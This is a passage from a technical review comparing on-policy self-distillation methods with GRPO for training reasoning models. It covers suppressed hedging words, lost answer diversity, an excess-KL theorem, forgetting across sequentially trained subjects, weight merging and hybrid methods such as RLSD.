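This is the best evidence that the lost words matter, but Kim and colleagues report no run that penalized equally common neutral words. A constant penalty on ten common words could disrupt a model whatever the words mean. The test also can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from that of the checking that follows, because a model that can't write "Wait" or "check" has lost its usual way of starting a check. In a model that reasons by writing, that loss may fully explain the penalty's effect.

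### Chemistry and mathematics

SDPO did well in chemistry even though the model used fewer of these words. Kim and colleagues explain this by task coverage, meaning how varied the problems are. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same six. The programming experiments trained and tested on the same 131 problems. In mathematics, the model trained on thousands of varied problems and was tested on different ones. A model can drop its doubts on familiar problems because the same methods keep working, but on unfamiliar ones it needs to notice when a method fails.

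They tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B, in direct mode, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics questions. With up to 128 questions, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to keep its training score below GRPO's. As the number of questions rose, GRPO's answers grew longer and its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved. SDPO lowered scores on those tests the most when it trained on the fewest questions, and even with the full dataset its scores stayed below the untrained model's.

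These runs show that shorter answers can help on a small training set and reduce accuracy elsewhere, but they don't establish that coverage is the cause. A smaller set also means each question is repeated more often, so the model may have memorized the answers. No run kept the number of questions fixed while varying their types, or widened the range of chemistry questions to see whether SDPO's advantage disappeared. Chemistry may also be a different kind of task, since choosing among four options can require less search than solving a competition problem. A broader training set reduced SDPO's accuracy losses on new problems, which suggests that the losses come from the distance between training and test problems rather than from breadth itself.

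### Losses when the model has room to think

The value of a long search also depends on whether the model has room to finish it. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models with OPSD on 15,000 mathematics problems. They cut training answers off at 4,096 tokens but allowed up to 38,912 in testing. These are average scores in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 16 attempts per problem:

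| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

When answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens in testing, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better. Their advantage shrank or reversed at higher limits because the untrained models benefited more from the extra tokens. At the highest limit, the trained models' answers were about four-fifths as long as the untrained models' answers.

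Shorter answers may explain why Wang and colleagues saw SDPO raise Qwen3-4B-Thinking's AIME score. Before training, their model scored only 32.7%, while similar models scored 64 to 80% on AIME in Kaur and colleagues' tests. If a tighter length limit cut off many of its answers, learning to write less would have let it finish more of them. When Kim and colleagues capped training answers at 4,096 tokens, SDPO's training score also rose quickly at first, but GRPO did better on the competition tests.

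The short training answers might explain the losses, so Kaur and colleagues ran a control in which they trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same length cap with Qwen3-8B as an external teacher. The student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solutions and fell to 35.0% when it included them. The cap alone therefore can't explain the losses, although it may have made them worse. No run used training answers as long as those in the tests.

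Two other changes made the training less harmful. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer, instead of a full solution, kept the models closer to their original behaviour. Training Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off barely changed its later score in thinking mode, which was 59.0%.

The researchers trace the losses to "forks", positions where several continuations are plausible and can lead to different lines of reasoning. They count a position as a fork when the most likely token has a probability below 25%. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, adding the full solution to the prompt lowered the median share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model that answers directly, the share stayed near 6%. In a few example passages, tokens such as "but" and "Maybe" also got strongly negative advantages from the informed teacher, even in a correct answer.

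The trained models' own wording changed less than this suggests. In 7,200 pairs of answers, the frequency per 1,000 tokens fell by 17% for checking words, 4% for hedges and only 2% for backtracking words. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that suppressed forks are the main cause of the lower scores.

### When answers get longer instead

Self-distillation can also lengthen answers. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) found that OPSD with a fixed teacher did so. Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics competitions fell from 46.8% to 42.4%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 47.6% to 49.5%. The researchers then also trained the student to match the teacher's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier position influences the next prediction. With this addition, Qwen3-4B reached 50.8%, and training generated 74% fewer tokens across the experiments.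 The shorter answers were better here, so length alone is a poor guide to whether a model has been damaged.

*E²-OPSD* (2026) describes a related failure called entropy overshoot, in which forward KL keeps spreading out the student's predictions because the student can't fully learn what the informed teacher's predictions contain. The shrinking answers reported above came from runs that used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the choice of divergence may explain some of the disagreement.

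### Better averages, less variety

A model can also lose variety without losing average accuracy. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared GRPO with SDPO on the four science subjects, using successful rollouts as the privileged context. In one version, three teachers with different successful rollouts scored each answer. Averages are in percent over three runs:

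| Training | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| SDPO, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| SDPO, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

With 15 more attempts, Olmo gained 22 points under GRPO but only about 6 under SDPO. Materials science was an exception, where Olmo did better with SDPO on both measures.

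Part of the gap may come from the multiple-choice format. A model that guesses differently each time will eventually pick the right option, so a high pass@16 can reflect inconsistent guessing as well as varied reasoning.

The researchers' graph task avoids this problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to write a path from a start node to a target through one of several chains, each made of words from one category, such as birds or fruits. Some chains were short and easy, and others were longer but equally valid. After SDPO training, the model did well on ordinary graphs but used the fewest categories across 64 answers. It failed completely on graphs where a missing link blocked the routes to one of the two targets. Answers after training with GRPO alone weren't very varied either, but an extra reward for taking different chains helped considerably.

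### How a common method crowds out a rare one

Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the narrowing by deriving the policy that training would reach if it ran to its optimum. With an outcome reward and a penalty for leaving the base policy, two equally correct answers keep the ratio of probabilities they started with, because the reward multiplies both by the same factor. With a self-teacher and reverse KL, the ratio for answers *y₁* and *y₂* becomes

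$$\frac{S^*(y_1)}{S^*(y_2)} = \frac{P_0(y_1)}{P_0(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\left[\log\frac{P_0(y_1\,|\,d)}{P_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{P_0(y_2\,|\,d)}{P_0(y_2)}\right]\right),$$

where P₀ is the base policy, *d* is the demonstration in the teacher's prompt and β is the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much more the demonstration favours *y₁* than *y₂*. With β at zero, this is the geometric mean of the teachers that reverse KL leads to in general.

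Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, using substitution 75% of the time and factoring 25%, and that a demonstration of either method triples that method's odds. Since demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, three-quarters of them use substitution. The average of the bracket is then 0.75 log 3 − 0.25 log 3 = 0.55. With β at zero, the odds of substitution rise from 3 to 5.2, and its probability from 75% to 84%. If the improved student then supplies both the teacher's weights and the next demonstrations, the same calculation gives 92% and then 96%, so factoring gradually disappears even though its answers are always correct.

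In this example, showing both methods equally often would leave the split at 75% to 25%. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested something similar on the graph task, using demonstrations from other models at several levels of variety, and the students ended up with little variety in every case. The theory assumes a teacher fixed at the base policy, whereas these runs used an EMA teacher, which can feed the student's growing preferences back into its targets. The theory also doesn't cover error messages, which depend on what the student wrote instead of promoting one solution.

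### Entropy as a warning sign

Entropy is easier to track than pass@k because measuring it doesn't require generating extra answers. Hübotter and colleagues found that in programming, adding the student's own attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy and reduced the average entropy of the trained student's predictions from 0.38 to 0.23. They explain that the attempt biases the teacher towards what the student already wrote, so the student explores less.

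Low entropy is a useful warning in a case like that, but high entropy doesn't show that a model is still trying different methods. On the science questions, models trained with SDPO had higher token entropy than those trained with GRPO, but lower pass@16. Token entropy can be high because a model varies its wording, even if it always uses the same method.

### What the August 2026 review treats as settled

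*One Symptom, Three Levers* defines collapse as a gradual narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce. It separates causes common to reinforcement learning and self-training from one specific to self-distillation. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that succeeded, and models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose rare answers first. In self-distillation, the teacher also favours whatever its privileged context implies and penalizes deliberation that the context makes unnecessary.

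The review lists three results as established: privileged context helps only when the student can reconstruct it in use, reference solutions are among the least transferable kinds of context, and neither average accuracy nor entropy reveals a collapse. The third has the best support, but the review mislabels its figures. It presents 71.9% and 73.4% as accuracy before and after self-distillation, but 71.9% is the accuracy of GRPO and 73.4% is that of the version with three demonstrations.

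The other two claims are too strong. Shrestha and Tessier improved students using solutions to unrelated problems, which no student could reconstruct. The review also ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest context, but Kaur and colleagues found it less harmful than a full solution. The review acknowledges that its ranking has only partial support and that no study has tested whether the proposed mechanism predicts which contexts cause collapse.

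There is also no consensus on a remedy. One proposal, from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), is to intervene only at positions where the student's predictions have high entropy, to protect the choices that determine the course of the reasoning.

### Wrong answers without a warning

Kim and colleagues warn that training which indiscriminately suppresses expressions of uncertainty may lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. They didn't test this directly, for instance by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without hedges. But the same training that made the DeepSeek model wrong more often also cut its expressed doubt by more than half, so a lack of expressed doubt became a less reliable sign that its answer was correct.

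One of their examples is an AIME problem about counting the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. After SDPO, the model correctly worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It then multiplied the ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the column numbers, which also forces the top row's digits to add up to 8. AIME answers never exceed 999, so even a brief check could have exposed the mistake. After GRPO, the model applied both conditions, tried several examples, raised the possibility that it had missed a constraint, and correctly answered 45.

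## Drift from the base model and forgetting across tasks

Training a model on one subject can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards causes comparatively little forgetting. The early papers on self-distillation predicted that it would share this advantage, because it also trains on the model's own rollouts.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets little

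In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, some with GRPO and some with conventional fine-tuning on fixed answers. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept their scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell. The GRPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the base policy, so such a penalty can't explain why these models forgot less.

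To look for the cause, the researchers reproduced the problem in a three-layer network. They trained it to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity, so many output distributions were equally correct. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognizing images of clothing. The KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

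They then worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL from the base model, and fine-tuned on those. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Training on fixed data can therefore cause little forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning data often moves the model far from the base model.

Reinforcement learning moves the model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a base policy has four equally likely answers to a question, two of them correct. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, of all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base. Under idealized conditions, a policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the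 closest such policy that the model can represent. They call this preference for solutions close to the base RL's Razor. They do not explain why a larger shift on the new task damages performance on old ones.

### The excess-KL theorem

In self-distillation, the student generates the text and is trained toward the teacher's target. Wang and colleagues prove that this target is generally further from the base policy than it needs to be to achieve the same success rate.

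For a given question, let P₀ be the base policy over complete answers and *z* its chance of being correct. Let B be the policy that matches the teacher's target exactly, and α its chance of being correct. Of all policies with success rate α, the closest to the base is

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha}{z}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-z}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

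The theorem is that B's extra distance from the base equals its distance from Q:

$$D_{KL}(B\,\|\,P_0) - D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) = D_{KL}(B\,\|\,Q) \geq 0.$$

The proof takes five steps:

1. Write Q(y) = w(y)P₀(y), where w is α/z for every correct answer and (1 − α)/(1 − z) for every wrong one.
2. It follows that log(B/P₀) = log(B/Q) + log w.
3. Average this over answers drawn from B. The left side becomes D_KL(B‖P₀) and the first term on the right becomes D_KL(B‖Q). Since B is correct with probability α, the average of log w is α log(α/z) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − z)).
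4. Q is also correct with probability α, so averaging log w over Q gives the same number. That average is D_KL(Q‖P₀), because log w = log(Q/P₀).
5. Subtracting D_KL(Q‖P₀) from both sides gives the theorem.

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the same steps prove that no policy with success rate α is closer to the base than Q. For answers written token by token, D_KL(B‖Q) is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over B's answers.

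In the example with four answers, suppose that success rises from 50% to 90%:

| | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Closest policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.368 |
| Teacher's target | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.896 |

The excess is 0.528 nats, which equals 0.88 log(0.88/0.45) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.45). All of it comes from preferring one correct answer to the other, which adds nothing to accuracy. The excess is 0.611 nats when measured in the opposite direction, from the base model to the trained model, as in the forgetting experiments.

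The excess drift disappears only if the teacher makes each token more likely in proportion to how much that token improves the chance of success. In practice, a self-teacher also shifts probability toward particular wording, lengths and methods, and each of these shifts moves the trained model further from the base model.

The theorem applies only to the exact target, and a run of 50 steps may end far from it. The proof is not specific to self-distillation, so a model trained with GRPO also has an excess whenever it favours some correct answers over others. The theorem also compares the two methods at the same success rate, but in practice they reach different accuracies. To link distance to forgetting, Wang and colleagues have to assume that, at equal success, a policy further from the base on the new task always forgets more.

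### Distance on the new task and on old ones

That assumption fails in some cases. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen base models on 50,000 mathematics problems with several methods. They measured how far each model's predictions had shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on mathematics and on seven unrelated benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy changes in percentage points:

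| Training | Shift on mathematics (0.01 nats) | Shift on other tasks (0.01 nats) | Mathematics accuracy | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 7.70 | 2.63 | +9.8 | −4.5 |
| GRPO | 4.06 | 0.34 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| OPSD, fixed teacher | 2.31 | 0.19 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The student taught by the larger Qwen3-8B shifted about a seventh as far on mathematics as the GRPO model did, yet it forgot more. Across methods, the shift on other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than the shift on mathematics did. This relationship is less surprising than the original law because the researchers measured forgetting on those same tasks, and it is less useful because a developer can't check every ability a model might lose.

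OPSD kept accuracy on other tasks within half a point of the base model in all four models in the main results. But it did little to improve their mathematics accuracy, which changed by between −3.0 and +1.1 points, while GRPO raised it by 5 to 14 points. In three of the four models, OPSD shifted the mathematics predictions about as far as GRPO did or further. This looks like excess drift because it brought little gain in accuracy, yet the models forgot almost nothing. These models had no instruction training, so they may have been poor at using a solution in the prompt.

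The same study shows that training on the student's own text doesn't prevent forgetting. Xu and colleagues distilled a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B into a fresh copy of the base model, using the fresh copy's rollouts. The student lost 4.1 points on other tasks, more than the 2.8 its teacher had lost. A student distilled from the GRPO-trained copy gained 0.8 points.

### Training on one subject

Wang and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on one subject at a time. The table shows changes in percentage points from the model before this training. The SDPO results use a fixed teacher. "Other subjects" is the average change over the eight tests outside the trained subject, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

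| Trained on | Trained subject, GRPO | Trained subject, SDPO | Other subjects, GRPO | Other subjects, SDPO | GPQA, GRPO | GPQA, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +12.0 | +23.7 | +1.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| Science | +8.5 | +18.9 | +0.8 | +5.8 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Tool use | +9.0 | +6.6 | +0.4 | +5.1 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Coding | +1.5 | +7.8 | +0.3 | +3.1 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

GPQA scores fell after every SDPO run, including the one on science. With a 5% EMA teacher, they fell by 4.6 to 7.1 points. The paper emphasizes these losses, but in three of the four runs, SDPO improved the other subjects more on average than GRPO did. Some of that improvement may not be real transfer. AIME scores rose by 15 to 23 points after SDPO training on science, tool use or coding, perhaps because shorter answers fit within the length limit.

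Wang and colleagues suggest that SDPO harms subjects most when they are at an intermediate distance from the training data, close enough for the updates to affect them but too different to benefit. For example, mathematics training lowered the score on logic puzzles by 7.1 points, while science training, whose questions are less similar to the puzzles, raised it by 8.2 points. But four of the six cases they class as intermediate involve GPQA, so the pattern may be specific to that test.

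The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because each SDPO step used 32 questions and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while each GRPO step used eight questions and a rate of 10⁻⁶. Smaller changes to the model usually cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* accounted for this by comparing methods at equal accuracy on the new task, but these experiments do not. In the coding run, GRPO gained only 1.5 points on coding, so its small losses on other subjects are weak evidence of better retention. Learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, since Kim and colleagues still saw SDPO's mathematics scores decline at GRPO's rate.

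### Four subjects in a row

The differences grew when the same model trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Scores are in percent, and the averages cover ten tests:

| After training on | GRPO, AIME | GRPO, tool use | GRPO, average | SDPO, AIME | SDPO, tool use | SDPO, average | SDPO with 5% EMA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 48.9 | 61.6 | 32.7 | 48.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
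| Mathematics | 44.7 | 50.5 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Then science | 54.9 | 52.1 | 66.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Then tool use | 56.2 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Then coding | 57.3 | 57.7 | 69.9 | 34.4 | 9.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

GRPO finished above the untrained model on all ten tests. SDPO with a fixed teacher was level with GRPO after two subjects but then fell far behind, losing most of its AIME gain and four-fifths of its original tool-use score.

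The AIME column is an imperfect measure of remembered mathematics, since GRPO's score rose by another 12.6 points after mathematics training had ended.

The tool-use score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the tool-use stage itself, so forgetting alone doesn't explain this result either. The score on BFCL, a related test, fell from 76.7% to 30.8%. When the same training started from the untrained model, it raised the first score by 6.6 points. Training on mathematics and science had evidently left the model unable to learn tool use with SDPO.

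The collapse with the 5% EMA teacher suggests why. The model endlessly repeated the typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. Mathematics and science answers need that command, but tool-use answers need a structured call instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the feedback loop between the student and its moving teacher.

Changing the order of subjects helped only partly. When coding came third instead of tool use, the model kept most of its other abilities, but its tool-use score still fell below 1%. When tool use came second, the model scored 12.7% on it immediately after that stage. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average score after the third stage from 0.05% to 23.5%, still far below the untrained model.

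The run with a fixed teacher also failed at tool use, even though a fixed teacher can't pick up the student's habits. The teacher's prompt may be part of the cause. The SDPO template printed in the paper contains an instruction to put the final answer in a box. If the training program also used this template for tool-use questions, it prompted the teacher for the wrong format. Training on tool use alone still worked, so the prompt can't be the only cause.

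Results for two other models differed widely. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 51.6% over eight tests before training. After training on three subjects, it averaged 71.8% with GRPO and 11.6% with SDPO. Mathematics training alone lowered the SDPO average to 34.9%. Olmo-3-7B-Think barely declined with SDPO, averaging 46.0% before training and 45.6% after all four subjects. With GRPO, its average rose to 59.9%.

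### Drift in weights and responses

Wang and colleagues measured how far each method moved the Qwen model by comparing its weight matrices before and after training. They compared each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies its main input directions, and measured how far those directions had rotated. GRPO changed the weights least, followed by SDPO with a fixed teacher, SDPO with a 5% EMA teacher, and SDPO with feedback on the chain of thought. Embeddings (numerical summaries) of the models' AIME answers also shifted more with SDPO than with GRPO.

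The gap in weight drift between GRPO and SDPO is hard to interpret because their learning rates differ. With AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, the size of each weight change depends mainly on the learning rate, so a rate ten times as high would produce much more drift whatever the loss. The ranking of the SDPO versions by drift is more informative because they share a learning rate.

The changes were also tiny, with singular values shifting by about one part in 100,000. Behaviour still changed a lot, which is consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight change predicts forgetting poorly. *RL's Razor* also explains that reinforcement learning can appear to leave most weights untouched because the usual 16-bit number format rounds very small updates to zero. Training in 32-bit precision gave identical performance, but the updates were no longer sparse.

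### Merging with the earlier weights

If training moves the model too far, one remedy is to move it part of the way back. For weights W₀ before training and W₁ after it, a linear merge uses

$$W = W_0 + s\,(W_1 - W_0),$$

where *s* is the share of the change to keep. A spectral merge first reduces each matrix's change to its few strongest directions, on the theory that the weaker ones contain mostly noise. Wang and colleagues tried both on the SDPO model trained on mathematics with a fixed teacher, keeping half of the change. The spectral merge in the table kept 16 directions.

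| | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 64.5 |
| SDPO | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| SDPO, linear merge | 51.7 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| SDPO, spectral merge | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 64.1 |

The linear merge kept 80% of the AIME gain and undid most of the loss on GPQA, but recovered only about a quarter of the loss on logic puzzles. The spectral merge undid more than two-thirds of both losses and kept about three-quarters of the AIME gain. Both merged models scored five to six points lower on AIME than the unmerged model, but still higher than GRPO.

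Merging requires no further training, only a saved copy of the earlier weights. But the researchers tested it only after mathematics training, where forgetting was mild, so it is unknown whether merging after each subject would prevent the failure on tool use.

### Studies that found little forgetting

The original SDPO results look better. After training Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, Hübotter and colleagues tested it on instruction following, general knowledge and two sets of open-ended requests. The average score was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. The 0.6-point gap between the two methods is small, and most of the decline under both was in creative writing. Still, the SDPO model improved considerably more at programming than the GRPO model without forgetting more.

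SDFT, which gives the teacher an expert demonstration for each question, did better still. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three new tasks separately and tested it on six general benchmarks, where the untrained model averaged 65.5%:

| New task | New task, fine-tuning | New task, SDFT | General benchmarks, fine-tuning | General benchmarks, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
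| Tool use | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT's average scores obscure some losses, the largest of which is in instruction following, which fell from 74.3% to 66.8% after chemistry training. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier gains with SDFT but lost them with fine-tuning.

The SDFT paper's explanation is almost the reverse of the excess-KL argument. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the teacher, a model with a demonstration in its prompt, is close to the nearest policy that always succeeds. As evidence, they cite its perfect tool-use score and its distance of only 0.68 nats from the base model. But if the base model's sampled answers succeed 42% of the time, any policy that always succeeds must be at least log(1/0.42) = 0.87 nats away, measured over whole answers. The reported 0.68 is below that minimum, so it probably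 measures something else, such as an average over tokens. It doesn't show that the teacher is as close to the base model as possible.

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, self-distillation can learn new tasks without losing old ones, while fine-tuning can forget them. They model reasoning as a path through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few difficult. The teacher's hint contains only the difficult steps, so training changes the model only at those points. Fine-tuning on a complete path changes every step along it, including routine steps that earlier tasks rely on. The proof requires tasks to be cleanly separable and related tasks to agree on the difficult steps. A written solution also differs from such a hint because it changes the teacher's predictions about phrasing throughout the answer.

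### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Privileged context | Teacher | Subjects in sequence | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | Expert demonstration for every question | EMA, 1 to 5% | Three | Fine-tuning |
| SDPO on LiveCodeBench | Successful rollouts and error messages | Slowly moving | One | GRPO |
| SDPO in sequence | Successful rollouts | Fixed or 5% EMA | Four | GRPO |
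| OPSD in *OPDArena* | Reference solutions | Fixed | One | GRPO and fine-tuning |

Part of the disagreement comes from which method self-distillation is compared with. After Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on three subjects in turn, Wang and colleagues measured averages of 0% for fine-tuning, 11.6% for SDPO and 71.8% for GRPO. Self-distillation can therefore retain more than fine-tuning but much less than GRPO. The LiveCodeBench result is also compatible with the later failures, because a model trained on one small set of problems does not accumulate changes from successive tasks.

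SDFT's nearly unchanged scores need further explanation, since neither the teacher nor the learning rate obviously accounts for them. Shenfeld and colleagues considered EMA rates up to 5% and learning rates around 10⁻⁵, similar to those in the runs that failed. They also found that an EMA teacher worked better than a frozen one.

The privileged context is a more likely cause. In SDFT, an expert demonstration shows the teacher the right format for every question, even if the student has forgotten it. In the four-subject SDPO runs, the solutions shown to the teacher had to come from the student's own successful rollouts. Once the student stopped producing valid tool calls, the teacher had few correct examples in its context. SDFT students picked up a habit similar to the boxed answers, sometimes opening with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Leaving the first few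 tokens out of the loss mostly removed these phrases, but it wouldn't fix a habit that appears at the end of an answer.

Answer length may also matter. SDFT's main runs capped answers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 14,336 in the four-subject runs, so there was less room for unreliable feedback. But dense feedback doesn't always harm long reasoning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with SDFT, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% and answers became only 9% shorter.

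The tests may also miss some damage. Benchmarks such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, two of SDFT's six, usually check which of several given texts the model rates most probable. A model that could no longer write a properly formatted answer might still score well on them. That limitation can't explain why SDFT's scores on the three trained tasks held up, because those tests required written answers. No study here trains models with SDFT and GRPO on the same sequence of subjects, so it is unclear whether expert demonstrations would close the gap with GRPO.

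## Letting the verified outcome set the direction

GRPO stayed stable in the runs where self-distillation collapsed, but it gives every token of an answer the same credit. Several methods combine the two. A checker's result on the whole answer determines whether its tokens become more or less likely, and the self-teacher only adjusts how much each token's probability changes.

### Adding the two advantages

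The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. Hübotter and colleagues tried

$$A_t = \lambda\,A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{T(y_t)}{S(y_t)}$$

with λ = 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. After 80 steps, Qwen3-0.6B did much better with the sum than with SDPO alone, while Qwen3-8B did slightly worse. They suggest that a weak model's corrections are less reliable, so the outcome reward steadies them, but that the same reward can hold back a stronger model.

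In the sum, the teacher's term can outweigh the checker's result. If two of eight rollouts are right, the version of GRPO used here gives each token of a wrong rollout an advantage of −0.25, or −0.225 after weighting. A token's total is still positive if the teacher gives it more than 9.5 times the probability that the student does, so the update reinforces that token even though the answer is wrong. The token may be part of a good step, or it may just be phrasing that the teacher tends to use.

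Yang and colleagues tested a similar mixture on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's with a tuned weight. The mixture averaged 52.9% on five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO alone. They attribute the lower score to a mismatch in scale, since the outcome advantage is bounded and the KL loss is not.

### RLSD: scaling without reversing

Their own method, RLSD (April 2026), multiplies instead of adding. For each token the student sampled, it computes

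$$w_t = \left(\frac{T(y_t)}{S(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}, \qquad \hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big],$$

where A is the rollout's GRPO advantage and ε is 0.2. The bracket is always positive, so every token keeps the sign that the checker gave its rollout. In a correct rollout, tokens the teacher favours gain more. In a wrong one the ratio is inverted, so tokens the teacher disfavours lose more.

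The derivative problem again has two correct rollouts out of eight. With λ at its starting value of 0.5, four tokens get these advantages:

| Token | Rollout | Student | Teacher | Self-distillation | GRPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | Correct | 0.98 | 0.999 | +0.02 | +1.73 | +1.75 |
| "Wait", after 14 | Correct | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 | +1.73 | +1.56 |
| "6", opening 6x + 2 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
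| "16" | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For "Wait", the ratio is 0.1, which clipping raises to 0.8. The multiplier is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the token still gains probability, whereas self-distillation would have sharply reduced its probability. For "16", the inverted ratio is 5, clipping lowers it to 1.2, and the multiplier is 1.1. The drawback of these limits, shown in the third row, is that RLSD barely reduces GRPO's undeserved penalty on the correct derivative.

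These adjustments are small and temporary. The multiplier starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which RLSD is ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues trained for 200 steps on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts, with only the final answer in the teacher's prompt. RLSD averaged 56.2%, up from 51.5% before training, and beat GRPO by 2.3 points. It also beat a GRPO run of 400 steps. That is a large improvement from changes of at most 10% in the first quarter of training. Early differences can compound because the student trains on its own later answers, but a gain this size needs replication.

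### What the fixed sign does not prevent

Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that RLSD cannot leak privileged information, arguing that the reference affects only the size of each token's update. This claim is too strong, because a weight update adds up the contributions of all the tokens, and changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the sum. The method does guarantee a tight limit on this effect.

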